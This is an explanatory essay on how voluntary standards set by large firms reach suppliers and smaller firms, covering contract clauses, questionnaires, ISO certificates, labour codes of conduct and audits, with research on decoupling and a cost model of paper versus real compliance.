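# How voluntary safety frameworks set by large firms spread to suppliers and smaller firms

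## How a large firm's standard reaches smaller firms

A voluntary framework is a set of practices that a firm or an industry body adopts without a legal duty to do so, such as a code on factory working conditions, a set of security controls, or a policy on testing AI models before release. Large firms often write such frameworks for themselves, and many spread to smaller firms that had no part in writing them, a process known as diffusion. The frameworks reach these firms through purchase contracts, questionnaires, certificates and terms of service, and a small firm that needs the business may have little choice about accepting them. Sociologists have studied since the 1970s how organisations adopt rules from outside, and whether this changes their daily work or only their paperwork.

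In 2022, five multinationals in the United States and Europe asked Turn, a San Francisco circular materials company with 30 employees, for data on its environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Turn had to fill in long questionnaires for their purchasing departments, according to *Think your company’s too small to worry about ESG reporting?* (2023), an article from the Swiss business school IMD. No American rule required a firm of that size to collect such data. Turn's founder, Ryan Everton, said his company managed because it already tracked most of it, but that other small businesses struggle with the depth of these surveys. A German tax advisory firm with fewer than 50 employees had never thought about collecting ESG data when a multinational asked for some, mainly to complete its own report on carbon emissions.

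A customer can go beyond requesting information in a questionnaire and require certain conduct in a contract. Suppose one of Turn's customers added these illustrative terms to its purchase agreement: the supplier shall comply with the customer's supplier code, impose the same duties on its subcontractors, and confirm its compliance in writing each year; the customer may end the agreement if the supplier breaches the code. The duty to bind subcontractors is a flow-down clause. The yearly confirmation is a self-attestation, a firm's signed statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. The customer's right to end the agreement gives the supplier a reason to comply with the other terms.

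The large firm is the buyer. First-tier suppliers sell to it directly, second-tier suppliers sell to the first tier, and so on back to the mine or farm.

### Upstream, downstream and sideways

Goods move down a supply chain towards the customer, so a buyer's demands on its suppliers move upstream. (A "flow-down clause", which passes a requirement from contractor to subcontractor, therefore moves upstream too.) The buyer has leverage because the supplier wants its order. It can use that leverage to get data, as Turn's customers did, or to get commitments as well. IMD gives the example of EDP, a Portuguese utility that wants 75% of its suppliers to adopt goals on decarbonisation and gender equality by 2030. A small supplier to EDP would have to measure its emissions and commit to reducing them.

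A provider can put pressure on the firms that depend on its product by setting conditions for its use. A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model, or modifies that model, is a downstream developer and works under the provider's terms of use. Although the small firm is the customer, it is the weaker party because the provider can cut off access and a replacement may be hard to find. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that firms in many industries now build on shared AI components, and they worry that a single fault could cascade through all of them. Because these firms share a provider, a change to its terms applies at once to every firm that uses the model, and no purchasing department has to negotiate it.

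Competitors also influence one another without any contract between them. A smaller AI developer might publish a frontier safety framework (a policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds) because the leading developers already have one and it would look odd without one.

Standards often spread both among competitors and from buyers to suppliers. Carmakers in the initiative Drive Sustainability and chemical companies in Together for Sustainability developed common supplier questionnaires, partly to spare suppliers from answering the same questions repeatedly. The companies first agreed on a standard with their competitors, then sent it to their suppliers.

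### Four channels

The most direct route is through contract conditions, which can require a specific practice, give the buyer a right to inspect, and set a penalty for violations. But a contract binds only the firms that sign it, and the buyer usually has no contract with its suppliers' own suppliers. Insurance contracts can have a similar effect. Tomei and colleagues describe how cyber insurers charge less to policyholders with good security, or turn away those whose security is too weak. A small firm may therefore face the same security requirement from both its customer and its insurer.

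Disclosure requests are the second channel. They don't formally require the supplier to change anything, though it can lose the order if it answers poorly. Some requests arise because the law requires a large company to report on its whole value chain, so it asks its suppliers for the figures. The EU calls this the trickle-down effect and has responded with a value-chain cap, which limits the sustainability information that reporting companies may require from firms with 1,000 employees or fewer.

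Buyers may not be able to take suppliers' answers at face value. Fraser, Müller and Schwarzkopf (2020), in *Dear supplier, how sustainable are you?*, analysed more than 25,000 responses that suppliers around the world gave to one global car company. Some came from a one-off questionnaire that the company had designed itself, others from an industry-wide questionnaire whose answers were validated and shared among buyers. The two covered similar ground, but their average scores differed. Because not every supplier answered both, the difference doesn't measure how much anybody exaggerated, but it suggests that a score depends on the questionnaire and the process around it as well as on the supplier. Fraser and colleagues identify two likely distortions, which are social desirability bias (the tendency to give answers that make a good impression) and fatigue from completing near-identical forms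 for different customers. They also cite earlier research by Roxas and Lindsay on small firms, in which purely self-administered questionnaires produced less accurate and overly positive reports.

Small firms also find these forms hard to answer. *Size Wise*, a piece from the sustainable-business organisation BSR, observes that most companies designed their supplier systems for large, fairly sophisticated suppliers. A question about the firm's "system for managing environmental risk" makes sense to a company with an environmental department. In a workshop of twelve people, the owner might just keep an eye on the risks, and the forms rarely have a place for that answer.

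Certificates are the third channel. An outside auditor certifies in writing that a firm meets a published standard. The best-known certificates are for the quality and environmental standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Once enough customers insist on a certificate, firms without one are ruled out before negotiations begin. A single audit can satisfy many of a supplier's customers and saves each buyer from doing its own checks, although the buyer then relies on an audit it did not observe.

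The last channel is imitation, which the law may later reinforce. When many firms copy a practice, it can become the standard for judging whether a firm is careful. Meyer and Rowan (1977) wrote in *Institutionalized Organizations* that using accepted business techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", and that courts' definitions of negligence and prudence help keep such practices in place. A common practice can therefore acquire some legal weight before any legislature acts. A statute may later make the practice compulsory for firms above a certain size. Smaller firms can still end up adopting it, because the larger firms pass the requirement on through contracts and questionnaires.

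### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

The channels explain how a requirement reaches a firm, but not why the firm gives in to it. The usual terms for explaining why come from DiMaggio and Powell (1983). In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, they asked why organisations in the same field look so much alike. They called the growing likeness isomorphism and named three pressures behind it.

Coercive pressure comes from organisations a firm depends on and from society's expectations. It can be formal, like a contract clause, or informal, like a hint from an important customer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A firm that doesn't know what works copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who have the same training and belong to the same associations bring the same idea of good practice to whatever firm employs them.

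All three pressures can spread the same certificate. One firm gets it because a customer insists, another because its rivals have it, and a third because its new quality manager regards it as part of the job. The three firms look the same from outside, so it is hard to tell afterwards which pressure led each one to adopt it. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, points out that many empirical researchers treated isomorphism, the process of firms becoming alike, as a cause of diffusion, when in the original theory it is a possible result. Firms can also become alike without any of the three pressures, because a practice is efficient and firms that lack it lose out to competitors.

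*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007), a meta-analysis of the quantitative studies of these ideas, found strong support for mimetic pressure and only mixed support for coercive and normative pressure. This is some evidence against the view that big customers drive the whole process, but it is weaker than it looks because the studies measure how similar the organisations in a field become. A buyer can get what it wants from its own suppliers without making the field more uniform, if other buyers want something different. Studies of coercive pressure also use two different measures, dependence on another organisation's resources and government mandates. Still, given the strong support for mimetic pressure, similar policies among a customer's suppliers are not enough to show the customer's power, because some suppliers may have copied each other.

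Heugens and Lander also found that firms that adopted the accepted structures tended to gain in reputation and public endorsement, which the researchers call symbolic performance. These firms did not tend to gain in substantive performance, such as lower compliance costs or a higher stock market value. If a firm is rewarded for being seen to adopt a practice, it has a reason to adopt the visible part and spend less on the rest.

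### When the policy and the work come apart

Meyer and Rowan had named this gap six years before DiMaggio and Powell's paper. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, its "blueprint for activities", from its members' daily work. They argue that the formal structure often reflects what the surrounding society regards as proper, and that conforming to those expectations brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps the work.

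General rules fit particular situations badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation that refuses the rules loses support. If it admits that its structure doesn't match its work, it loses the legitimacy it wanted, and if it promises to reform, it concedes that the present arrangement is wrong. Meyer and Rowan think the stable answer is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the formal structure, lets the work vary with practical needs, and minimises inspection so that nobody has to confront the difference. In their example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

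Outsiders help to keep this going. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies tend to accept credentials at face value, because that is easier and more stable than checking them. A purchasing department does much the same when it files a signed questionnaire without ever asking a follow-up question.

A smaller firm implements a customer's standard substantively if it uses the required practice in its daily work, and symbolically if it has the document or certificate but doesn't use the practice. (Heugens and Lander use "symbolic" differently, to describe the rewards a firm receives.) Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. People in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and they declined to say whether such organisations serve society worse in the long run. A small firm can also have careful habits but nothing written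 down. It would score lower on a questionnaire than a careless firm with a good template.

Their essay is theoretical, with examples drawn largely from schools and hospitals, and it does not test its claims on suppliers. But it suggests that the problem will arise where an organisation's output is hard to judge, because customers then have to rely on confidence instead of measurement. When customers can easily evaluate the output, they gain rights of inspection, and the organisation's survival depends on its performance. A buyer can measure a bolt on delivery, but that won't show whether the workers who made it got their overtime pay or whether the supplier's office locks former employees out of its computers. Voluntary frameworks deal mostly with practices like these.

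### The supplier's choice

Part of the explanation for decoupling is plain money. A small model shows the trade-off; its figures are illustrative and come from no study.

Let M be the yearly margin the supplier earns on a contract, before any compliance costs. Let P be the cost of paper compliance (writing the policy, filling in the forms) and S the cost of real compliance, paperwork included. Let d be the chance that the customer catches paper compliance and ends the contract, in which case the supplier loses M but has already spent P. The supplier then has three options:

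- real compliance, worth M − S
- paper compliance, worth (1 − d) × M − P on average
- giving up the contract, worth 0

Real compliance is more profitable than paper compliance when M − S > (1 − d) × M − P, which simplifies to d × M > S − P. The expected loss from getting caught must exceed the money saved by faking compliance. Real compliance must also be more profitable than walking away, which requires M > S.

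Suppose the paperwork alone (P) costs a supplier $15,000 and real compliance (S) costs $50,000, so faking it saves $35,000. If a supplier caught faking loses a margin of $100,000, real compliance is more profitable once the chance of being caught (d) is above 0.35. If the customer would catch only one faker in ten, d is 0.1, and a supplier who thinks only about money will produce the paperwork without doing the safety work.

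| Yearly margin | Real compliance | Paper, d = 0.10 | Paper, d = 0.50 | Paper, d = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | −$10,000 | $21,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| $200,000 (two customers, one standard) | $150,000 | $165,000 | $85,000 | $45,000 |

If a second customer of the same size accepts the same standard, the supplier still pays for compliance only once but now has $200,000 of margin at risk, with the same chance d of losing each contract. The threshold falls to 0.175, though neither customer has spent more on inspection. If the second customer instead requires a completely different standard, the compliance cost doubles as well and the threshold returns to 0.35. Sharing a standard therefore gives suppliers a stronger incentive to comply, in addition to saving them time.

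On the smallest contracts, with a margin of $40,000, real compliance loses the supplier $10,000 a year, so no level of checking will make the supplier comply properly. Paper compliance is its best option while d is below 0.625. Above that, paper compliance loses money too, and the supplier gives up the contract. A buyer that tightens its audits may then report a higher compliance rate partly because some small suppliers have left. Money or help would change the small supplier's practice. If the buyer covered $15,000 of the cost of real compliance, the supplier would clear $5,000 by complying properly, and would prefer that to paper compliance once d passed 0.5.

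The model leaves out several factors. It treats the practice as a pure cost, but better quality control or security may save the supplier money, which would reduce S. A supplier that expects to keep the customer for years also has more to lose than one year's margin. Both factors lower the threshold. However, auditors make mistakes, and a firm that might fail an inspection despite honest work has less reason to pay for the practice. Few small firms could put a number on d. The model also omits owners who will do the right thing at a loss or refuse to sign something untrue.

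It also applies to downstream pressure, except that for a firm that builds on another company's AI model, M is the margin on everything that would stop working if the provider withdrew access. For some firms that is the whole business, so even a small chance of getting caught could be enough to make them comply, provided they can afford real compliance.

### What gets lost between tiers

A requirement also has to reach suppliers before they can comply with it or fake compliance. Suppose each firm in a supply chain, starting with the buyer, passes the requirement on to its own suppliers 70% of the time. It would then reach 70% of first-tier links, 49% of second-tier links (0.7 × 0.7), and about 34% of third-tier links. At a rate of 90%, it would reach about 73% of third-tier links.

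Flow-down clauses are meant to raise that rate. But the buyer relies on its first-tier supplier to enforce them, and that supplier may be a small firm with little influence over its own suppliers. Most of the buyer's tools also reach only first-tier suppliers, including the industry questionnaires that Fraser and colleagues describe.

The 34% figure depends on each step being independent of the others, which may not be true of real supply chains. If 70% of chains passed the requirement on at every step and the rest never did, 70% of third-tier links would receive it. Receiving a requirement also doesn't guarantee that a firm follows it. If half of the third-tier firms that received the requirement in the original example used the practice in their daily work, the buyer's standard would be in use at about 17% of third-tier links, even though the buyer could truthfully say that its contracts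 require it throughout the chain.

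## ISO quality and environmental certificates spread by customers

During the 1980s, large manufacturers, and carmakers such as Ford and Toyota in particular, moved from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting the factories that made them. A supplier with six customers could face six audits and have to keep six sets of documents. ISO published ISO 9000, its family of standards for quality management, in 1987. The idea was to replace the repeated inspections with one audit by an outsider, as Castka and Corbett (2013), in *Management Systems Standards*, recount in their review of more than 200 empirical studies. ISO 14001, for environmental management, followed in 1996. By the end of 2012, more than 1.1 million organisations in over 180 countries had adopted ISO 9000, and over 280,000 had adopted the environmental standard. (Since 2000, firms have certified to a single member of the quality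 family, ISO 9001, but researchers often use the family name for both.)

### What the certificate covers

Most ISO standards are technical. For example, an inspector can measure a shipping container to see whether it complies. A management standard instead covers how a firm organises its work. For ISO 9000, the firm writes a quality manual that covers, among other things, how it reviews contracts, controls designs, buys materials and inspects what it makes. An auditor then checks whether the manual is adequate and whether staff follow it. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) stress in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* that the certificate does not concern the quality of the final product. A factory that makes flimsy umbrellas can be certified if every umbrella meets the specification its customers agreed to.

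ISO 14001 works much the same way. The firm writes an environmental policy, sets measurable targets, puts a senior manager in charge and trains its staff. Berliner and Prakash (2013) write in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* that the firm must also obey local environmental law, even where the authorities don't enforce it. But because each firm chooses its own targets, one plant may aim to cut its solvent waste by 2% and its neighbour by 20%, and both can be certified.

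Castka and Corbett point out that standards that have to suit both steel mills and sandwich shops can't contain detailed performance requirements. They rest on the assumption that a firm will usually get good results if it has sensible procedures and follows them. ISO has since applied the same approach to other fields, including information security (ISO 27001) and AI (ISO 42001).

### The certification cycle and who pays for it

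A firm that wants a certificate first writes down its procedures, often with a consultant's help. It then hires a certification body, whose auditors read the documents and visit the site. Guler and colleagues report that the process takes from nine months to more than two years. The certificate usually lasts three years, with regular audits during that time.

They put the average cost of ISO 9000 certification at $187,000 in 1996 figures, with a range from $50,000 to several million dollars. For ISO 14001, Berliner and Prakash give $25,000 to over $100,000 per site. The average ISO 9000 cost equals almost two years of the $100,000 annual margin in the supplier's-choice model. Firms may recover some of this money. Clougherty and Grajek (2012), in *International Standards and International Trade*, cite an estimate that certification saved a mid-sized American firm $200,000 a year on average,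 but also evidence that firms which already had good quality systems can lose money on the extra documents and delays.

A firm chooses its certification body and pays for the audit. The certification body in turn chooses its own inspector, an accreditation body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which sometimes takes part in the certifier's audits. An auditor who fails too many clients may therefore lose business to a more lenient one. Researchers have since studied this conflict of interest in experiments with factory auditors.

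Accreditation is supposed to limit this problem. National accreditation bodies can join an international agreement to recognise one another's work. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) analyses trade between pairs of countries, and its results suggest that this recognition makes an ISO 9000 certificate a stronger signal to foreign customers. The results don't show whether the audits are stricter.

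### How carmakers and other customers made it a condition

ISO certification is voluntary, but customers can come close to making it compulsory. In a 1991 survey that Guler and colleagues cite, more than half of the large firms in five European countries required their suppliers to be certified to ISO 9000. American multinationals, including the three big Detroit carmakers, used criteria from the standard to certify their own suppliers. Governments also pushed firms toward certification. The European Community built ISO 9000 into its product rules for the single market, and many public agencies came to require the certificate from their contractors.

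Carmakers then did something similar with ISO 14001, though accounts differ on how firm the demand was. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) write in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* that Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced they would give preference to certified plants. Berliner and Prakash write that General Motors, Ford and BMW require certification from their overseas suppliers. A supplier whose main rival is already certified may not notice much difference between a preference and a requirement.

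A carmaker has good reason to want outside assurance about its suppliers. King and colleagues give the example of Ford, which could not observe whether Bridgestone-Firestone was keeping up the process controls its tires depended on. Quality management broke down at one plant during a strike, the plant produced faulty tires, and both companies suffered severe losses. King and colleagues expected certificates to be most common where buyers have the most trouble observing their suppliers, and found that American plants were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 when their potential buyers were far away.

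### Evidence that customers spread the standard

In September 1993, firms in the United Kingdom held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 ISO 9000 certificates, or 60%. By December 1998, the world total had risen to 271,847 and the British share had fallen to 22%.

One explanation is that European firms certified first and told their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. Under this explanation, once the standard had entered a country, other firms there adopted it too, even if they sold nothing to Europe. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, split this claim into four necessary conditions and tested them on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. His results are consistent with part of the global diffusion having passed from customers to suppliers. He concludes that a firm that exports goods to a country may also be importing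 that country's management practices.

Customer demand may directly explain only part of the spread, because some firms seek a certificate after seeing a neighbour's. This is imitation, even if a European customer's demand brought the neighbour's certificate into the country. Firm-level data help distinguish the two because national totals don't show which firms certified or who their customers were.

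National totals do allow comparisons across many more countries. Guler and colleagues used them for 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. To measure how exposed a country was to the standard through trade, they added up the following figure for all its trading partners:

certificates in the partner country × (partner's share of the country's total trade)²

Squaring the share gives extra weight to close trading relationships. A country that did half its trade with Germany, which had 24,055 certificates in 1998, and half with Kenya, which had 416, would have an exposure of about 6,118. If Germany's share were a tenth and Kenya's nine tenths, exposure would be about 578.

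Countries with higher exposure in one year had more certificates the next. A 10% increase in exposure went with an estimated increase of roughly 7% in certificates. The estimate was only about 1.4% for the same increase in exposure to countries that traded in the same kinds of goods, whose firms were therefore likely competitors. Countries also gained more certificates when foreign multinationals or the government had a larger presence in the economy, as one would expect if powerful buyers were pushing the standard. The number of technical publications in a country, a rough measure of its expertise in production and quality, made no clear difference in the main model.

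This seems to support customer pressure more strongly than the mixed evidence that Heugens and Lander found for coercion. But a close trading partner's companies may demand certificates or simply share their experience, and Guler and colleagues accept that their trade measure can't separate the two. Their measure of government presence is also crude, because it counts all government consumption and not just purchases from suppliers.

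The evidence on trade is less consistent for ISO 14001. Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification*, studied 56 countries over nine years. They found that ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbouring countries and trading partners, while ISO 14001 spread mainly between countries that were close geographically or culturally. But Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011), in *Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, found that trade relations mattered for ISO 14001 in both the early and later years of its spread.

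The explanation may be that trade pressure works only in some countries. In data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, Berliner and Prakash found that exports to countries where ISO 14001 was common encouraged certification only if the exporter's own country had weak regulation, which they measured by corruption. They reason that a foreign buyer needs a private certificate less when it trusts the supplier's government to enforce environmental law. An effect confined to some countries could easily disappear in a study that averages over all of them.

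### When the certificate becomes a trade barrier

If certificates help firms win orders, firms without them may lose orders. Clougherty and Grajek looked for this effect in exports between 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005.

Certificates in the exporting country can reassure foreign buyers about quality. Certificates in the importing country can help or hinder foreign sellers, who face one known standard instead of different rules from each customer but have to pay to meet it. When firms in both countries use the standard, they share a language for describing how they work, which makes it easier to do business.

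A country's own certificates helped its exports almost everywhere. On average, 10% more certificates went with about 0.6% more exports. The effect of a trading partner's certificates depended on how many the country had itself. If it had fewer than about 0.31 per million inhabitants, further adoption by the partner reduced its exports to that partner. The countries in the sample had passed this low threshold by 2005, but the calculation covers only the direct effect on trade between two countries. When Clougherty and Grajek also included indirect effects through trade with other countries, roughly half the countries lost exports on average as their partners adopted the standard. Most of these were developing countries or former planned economies.

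Their earlier paper, *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, found that ISO 9000 raised exports from developing countries but made no difference to exports from developed ones. This is compatible with the later finding, although the two sound like opposites. If foreign buyers are unsure about firms in a poor country, a certificate is worth more to those firms, and they lose more by not having one.

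I would be cautious about the size of the barrier, though, and about the method behind it.

Exports can cause certification as well as result from it, so Clougherty and Grajek needed to isolate the ISO 9000 adoption that trade had not caused. They did this using the number of ISO 14001 certificates, assuming that domestic environmental policy drives those certificates and trade does not. Berliner and Prakash's results cast doubt on that assumption for countries with weak regulation, which probably include many of those that appeared to lose exports. The idea of a barrier remains plausible, especially for small firms, because earlier research found that their compliance costs were substantial.

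### Suppliers that use the system and suppliers that don't

The evidence so far does not show that certified firms work differently from uncertified ones. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed 172 certified suppliers in China. All had passed an audit, but some used the standard in their daily work more than others. Suppliers used it more when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish violations.

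This is close to what the supplier's-choice model predicts, since monitoring raises the chance of getting caught and sanctions make the consequences worse. It also suggests that passing the certification audit did not ensure that suppliers were equally careful, because their care still varied with customers' behaviour. However, a survey relies on firms' own accounts of what they do, and it can't easily show whether monitoring made suppliers more careful or demanding customers had picked careful suppliers to begin with.

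King and colleagues observed what factories did without asking them about the standard. American factories that generate toxic waste above certain levels must report to the government what they changed to reduce it and where the ideas came from. If the ideas came from sources such as internal audits or a formal suggestion scheme for employees, the researchers counted the factory as having a working environmental management system.

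In a sample of 7,899 plants, those with an ISO 14001 certificate were more likely to have a working environmental management system, and plants with a working system tended to improve their environmental performance the following year. Buyers could therefore learn something about a plant from its certificate. But King and colleagues found no significant evidence that certification itself led to improvement, and certified plants tended to generate more waste than others of the same size in the same industry. The researchers warn that most plants had not held their certificates for long, which makes any improvement hard to detect.

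Suppliers to the car industry were much more likely to certify to ISO 14001, but there was no evidence that they were more likely to have a working environmental management system. The records of which plants had a system date from before 1995, and ISO 14001 came out in 1996. The comparison therefore suggests that car suppliers had no head start in environmental management, so their later certificates probably had more to do with their customers than with old habits. It can't show whether those certificates then changed anything inside the plants.

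Other plants had followed environmental practices for years before they were certified, and ISO 14001 gave them a credible way to tell their customers. King and colleagues call this "reverse decoupling".

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly. Among certified facilities, only those that had implemented the standard well outperformed the uncertified ones.

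An average can hide a difference like this. Suppose three in ten certified plants implement the standard well and pollute 10% less as a result, while the rest change nothing. The certified group as a whole pollutes only 3% less, which a study could easily miss. But the plants that implement a standard well may be the well-run ones, which would have polluted less anyway.

### Why other studies find that certification works

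Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive than non-adopters, and the survivors had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Castka and Corbett reviewed the wider literature and concluded with "a heavily qualified 'yes'" that the standards improve performance. They consider the evidence stronger for ISO 9000 than for ISO 14000.

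Some of the disagreement arises because some studies compare emission levels while others compare changes in emissions. For example, a plant might emit 120 tonnes of a pollutant when similar plants emit 100, then get certified and cut its emissions to 105 while the others fall to 97. Researchers could correctly find that the certified plant is still 8% dirtier, or that it cut its emissions by 12.5% compared with 3% for the others. The certificate is therefore a poor guide for a buyer that wants a clean supplier, but it may be a reasonable sign that a dirty supplier is trying to improve.

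The certificate might not have caused even the larger cut. Plants that certify after an unusually bad year will tend to look better the next year whatever they do. Potoski and Prakash reduced this problem by controlling for past emissions but, as King and colleagues point out, they did not separate the effect of having a management system from the effect of having a certificate. If the system causes the improvement, a comparison of certified with uncertified plants will attribute some of the system's benefit to the certificate, even at plants that had the system long before they certified. King and colleagues believe the two sets of results are consistent for this reason.

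Selection is harder to deal with in Levine and Toffel's study. They matched adopters with similar companies, but owners know things that don't appear in the records. A company that is about to close is unlikely to spend a year on a quality manual. One that expects a large order from a customer who insists on ISO 9001 will get the certificate and then grow because of the order.

Their outcomes also don't show how the certificate helped. Sales and jobs should grow whether the certificate leads the firm to make better products or merely lets it bid for contracts that were closed to it before. Terlaak and King (2006), whose work Clougherty and Grajek cite, found that certified facilities grew more where buyers had many suppliers to choose from and couldn't easily judge them. This fits the second explanation, though it doesn't rule out the first. The owner benefits either way, but the customer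 who demanded the certificate gets better quality only if the firm's products improve.

These averages also combine firms that wanted a management system with firms that certified because a customer told them to. A small supplier in the second group may have little use for the system beyond keeping the contract. If Christmann and Taylor's results hold outside China, how well such a supplier follows the system will depend largely on whether the customer keeps checking after certification.

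## Labour codes of conduct imposed on supplier factories

Since the 1990s, many clothing and shoe brands have written rules on how their suppliers' factories must treat workers, and they send auditors to check that the factories comply for as long as they buy from them. Some brands and auditing companies have opened their records to researchers, so there is more evidence about what happens inside these factories than there is for ISO certificates.

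### How brands came to write codes

Nike designs and sells shoes but contracts out the manufacturing. In the early 1990s, activists and journalists reported low pay and abuse at its contractors in Indonesia. Nike first replied that it did not own the factories, which satisfied few critics. In 1992 it wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers, a year after the jeans maker Levi Strauss had written one of the first. The campaigns continued, and in 1998 Nike's founder, Phil Knight, conceded that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised a higher minimum age for workers, cleaner factory air and a role for outside groups in monitoring.

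The campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok in Indonesia also led the Indonesian government to raise minimum wages, according to research by Harrison and Scorse cited in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). Workers' real wages rose substantially, at some cost to the firms but with no significant effect on employment.

Codes soon spread to companies that activists had not targeted. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite a finding that every Fortune 500 company had adopted this kind of supplier monitoring by 2007. They attribute its appeal to the risk to buyers' reputations. When the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 garment workers, the public directed most of its anger at the retailers whose clothes the workers had been sewing.

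A typical code covers child labour, forced labour, working hours, minimum pay, safety and discipline. Local law already requires much of this. The brand adds enforcement in countries where labour inspectors are scarce or take bribes.

### Code, audit, corrective plan, threat

The brand makes the code a condition of its purchase contract. It then sends auditors, from its own staff or a specialised company, who inspect the production floor, check payroll records and interview workers. They record each violation, such as a blocked fire exit or a week of unpaid overtime. The factory agrees to a corrective action plan with a deadline for each problem, and the auditors return to check. If the factory has not kept to the plan, the brand can reduce its orders or stop buying from the factory.

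A brand that leaves a factory loses a supplier that knows its products, and the workers the code should protect may lose their jobs. A factory manager who understands this may doubt that the brand will ever leave. In the supplier's-choice model, a violation that the customer finds and then tolerates counts the same as one it never finds.

Amengual and Distelhorst studied how suppliers to the clothing company Gap responded to the threat of smaller orders. According to Boudreau, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares factories that barely failed an audit with factories that barely passed. The two groups should be similar apart from the grade. A failing grade improved compliance when it came with the threat of smaller orders.

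### Nike's own audit records

*Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used results that Nike provided from audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Nike's most detailed audit covered hiring, pay, the treatment of workers and their communication with managers, and gave each factory a percentage score. The average was about 65%, with some factories near 90% and others near 20%. Nike also gave factories a simpler grade from A to D. Over time, almost four in five kept the same grade or dropped to a lower one.

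Grades can drop because auditors become stricter, so this record does not prove that conditions failed to improve. But Nike had put a lot of money and staff into monitoring, and monitoring alone had brought little visible improvement. Nike was not unusual in this, as *Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke) cites several studies in which serious labour and environmental violations persisted at exporters under private codes.

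Conditions improved considerably at factories where Nike combined monitoring with help in scheduling work and raising quality and efficiency. This help might matter because a factory that plans badly reaches the shipping date with shirts still unsewn, and the manager keeps everyone late. An auditor can record the overtime every year without changing the schedule that causes it.

A later study, *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), examined this kind of help directly. Nike had encouraged its clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and catch defects early. The study compared changes at factories that did and did not adopt it, across more than 300 factories. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations of labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but had no effect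 on health and safety. This makes sense if overtime is partly a planning problem, because better production planning would reduce overtime but not fix hazards such as locked fire exits. However, the factories that adopted lean methods may have had more ambitious managers, who might have improved pay and hours anyway.

### What auditors record

An audit result also depends on the auditor. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a working-conditions standard set by a respected non-profit organisation. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

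Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so they could compare results at the same factory under different conditions. The company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the worst factories always got the same kind of team. Audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations.

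| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | almost 0.5 more |
| Team's best-trained auditor has taken one more course | 0.14 more |

Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories are women and that they talk more openly to female auditors. Even so, audits may rarely uncover some problems. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’* cites a BSR analysis of audits in Sedex, a system companies use to share audit reports. Of 235,000 violations over three years, only 935, or about 0.4%, were specific to gender. Harassment is hard to detect from payroll records, and workers may not want to describe it to a stranger who visits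 for only a day.

The differences in the table are small, but Short and colleagues could only compare auditors with one another. They had no independent record of the factories, so they could not tell how much every team missed. They also left out violations of the right to organise because auditors interpreted these differently from country to country.

Auditors recorded about 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. This decline looks more encouraging than Nike's grades. Some factories probably fixed their problems, but others may instead have learned what auditors look for.

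### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Measuring how much auditors miss requires independent checks of the same factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used such checks in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The auditors they studied measured pollution and reported to a government regulator as well as to the plant. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, as suppliers do in some labour audits.

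Under the system's existing safeguards, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a dishonest auditor could lose its licence. Even so, plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were probably making them up.

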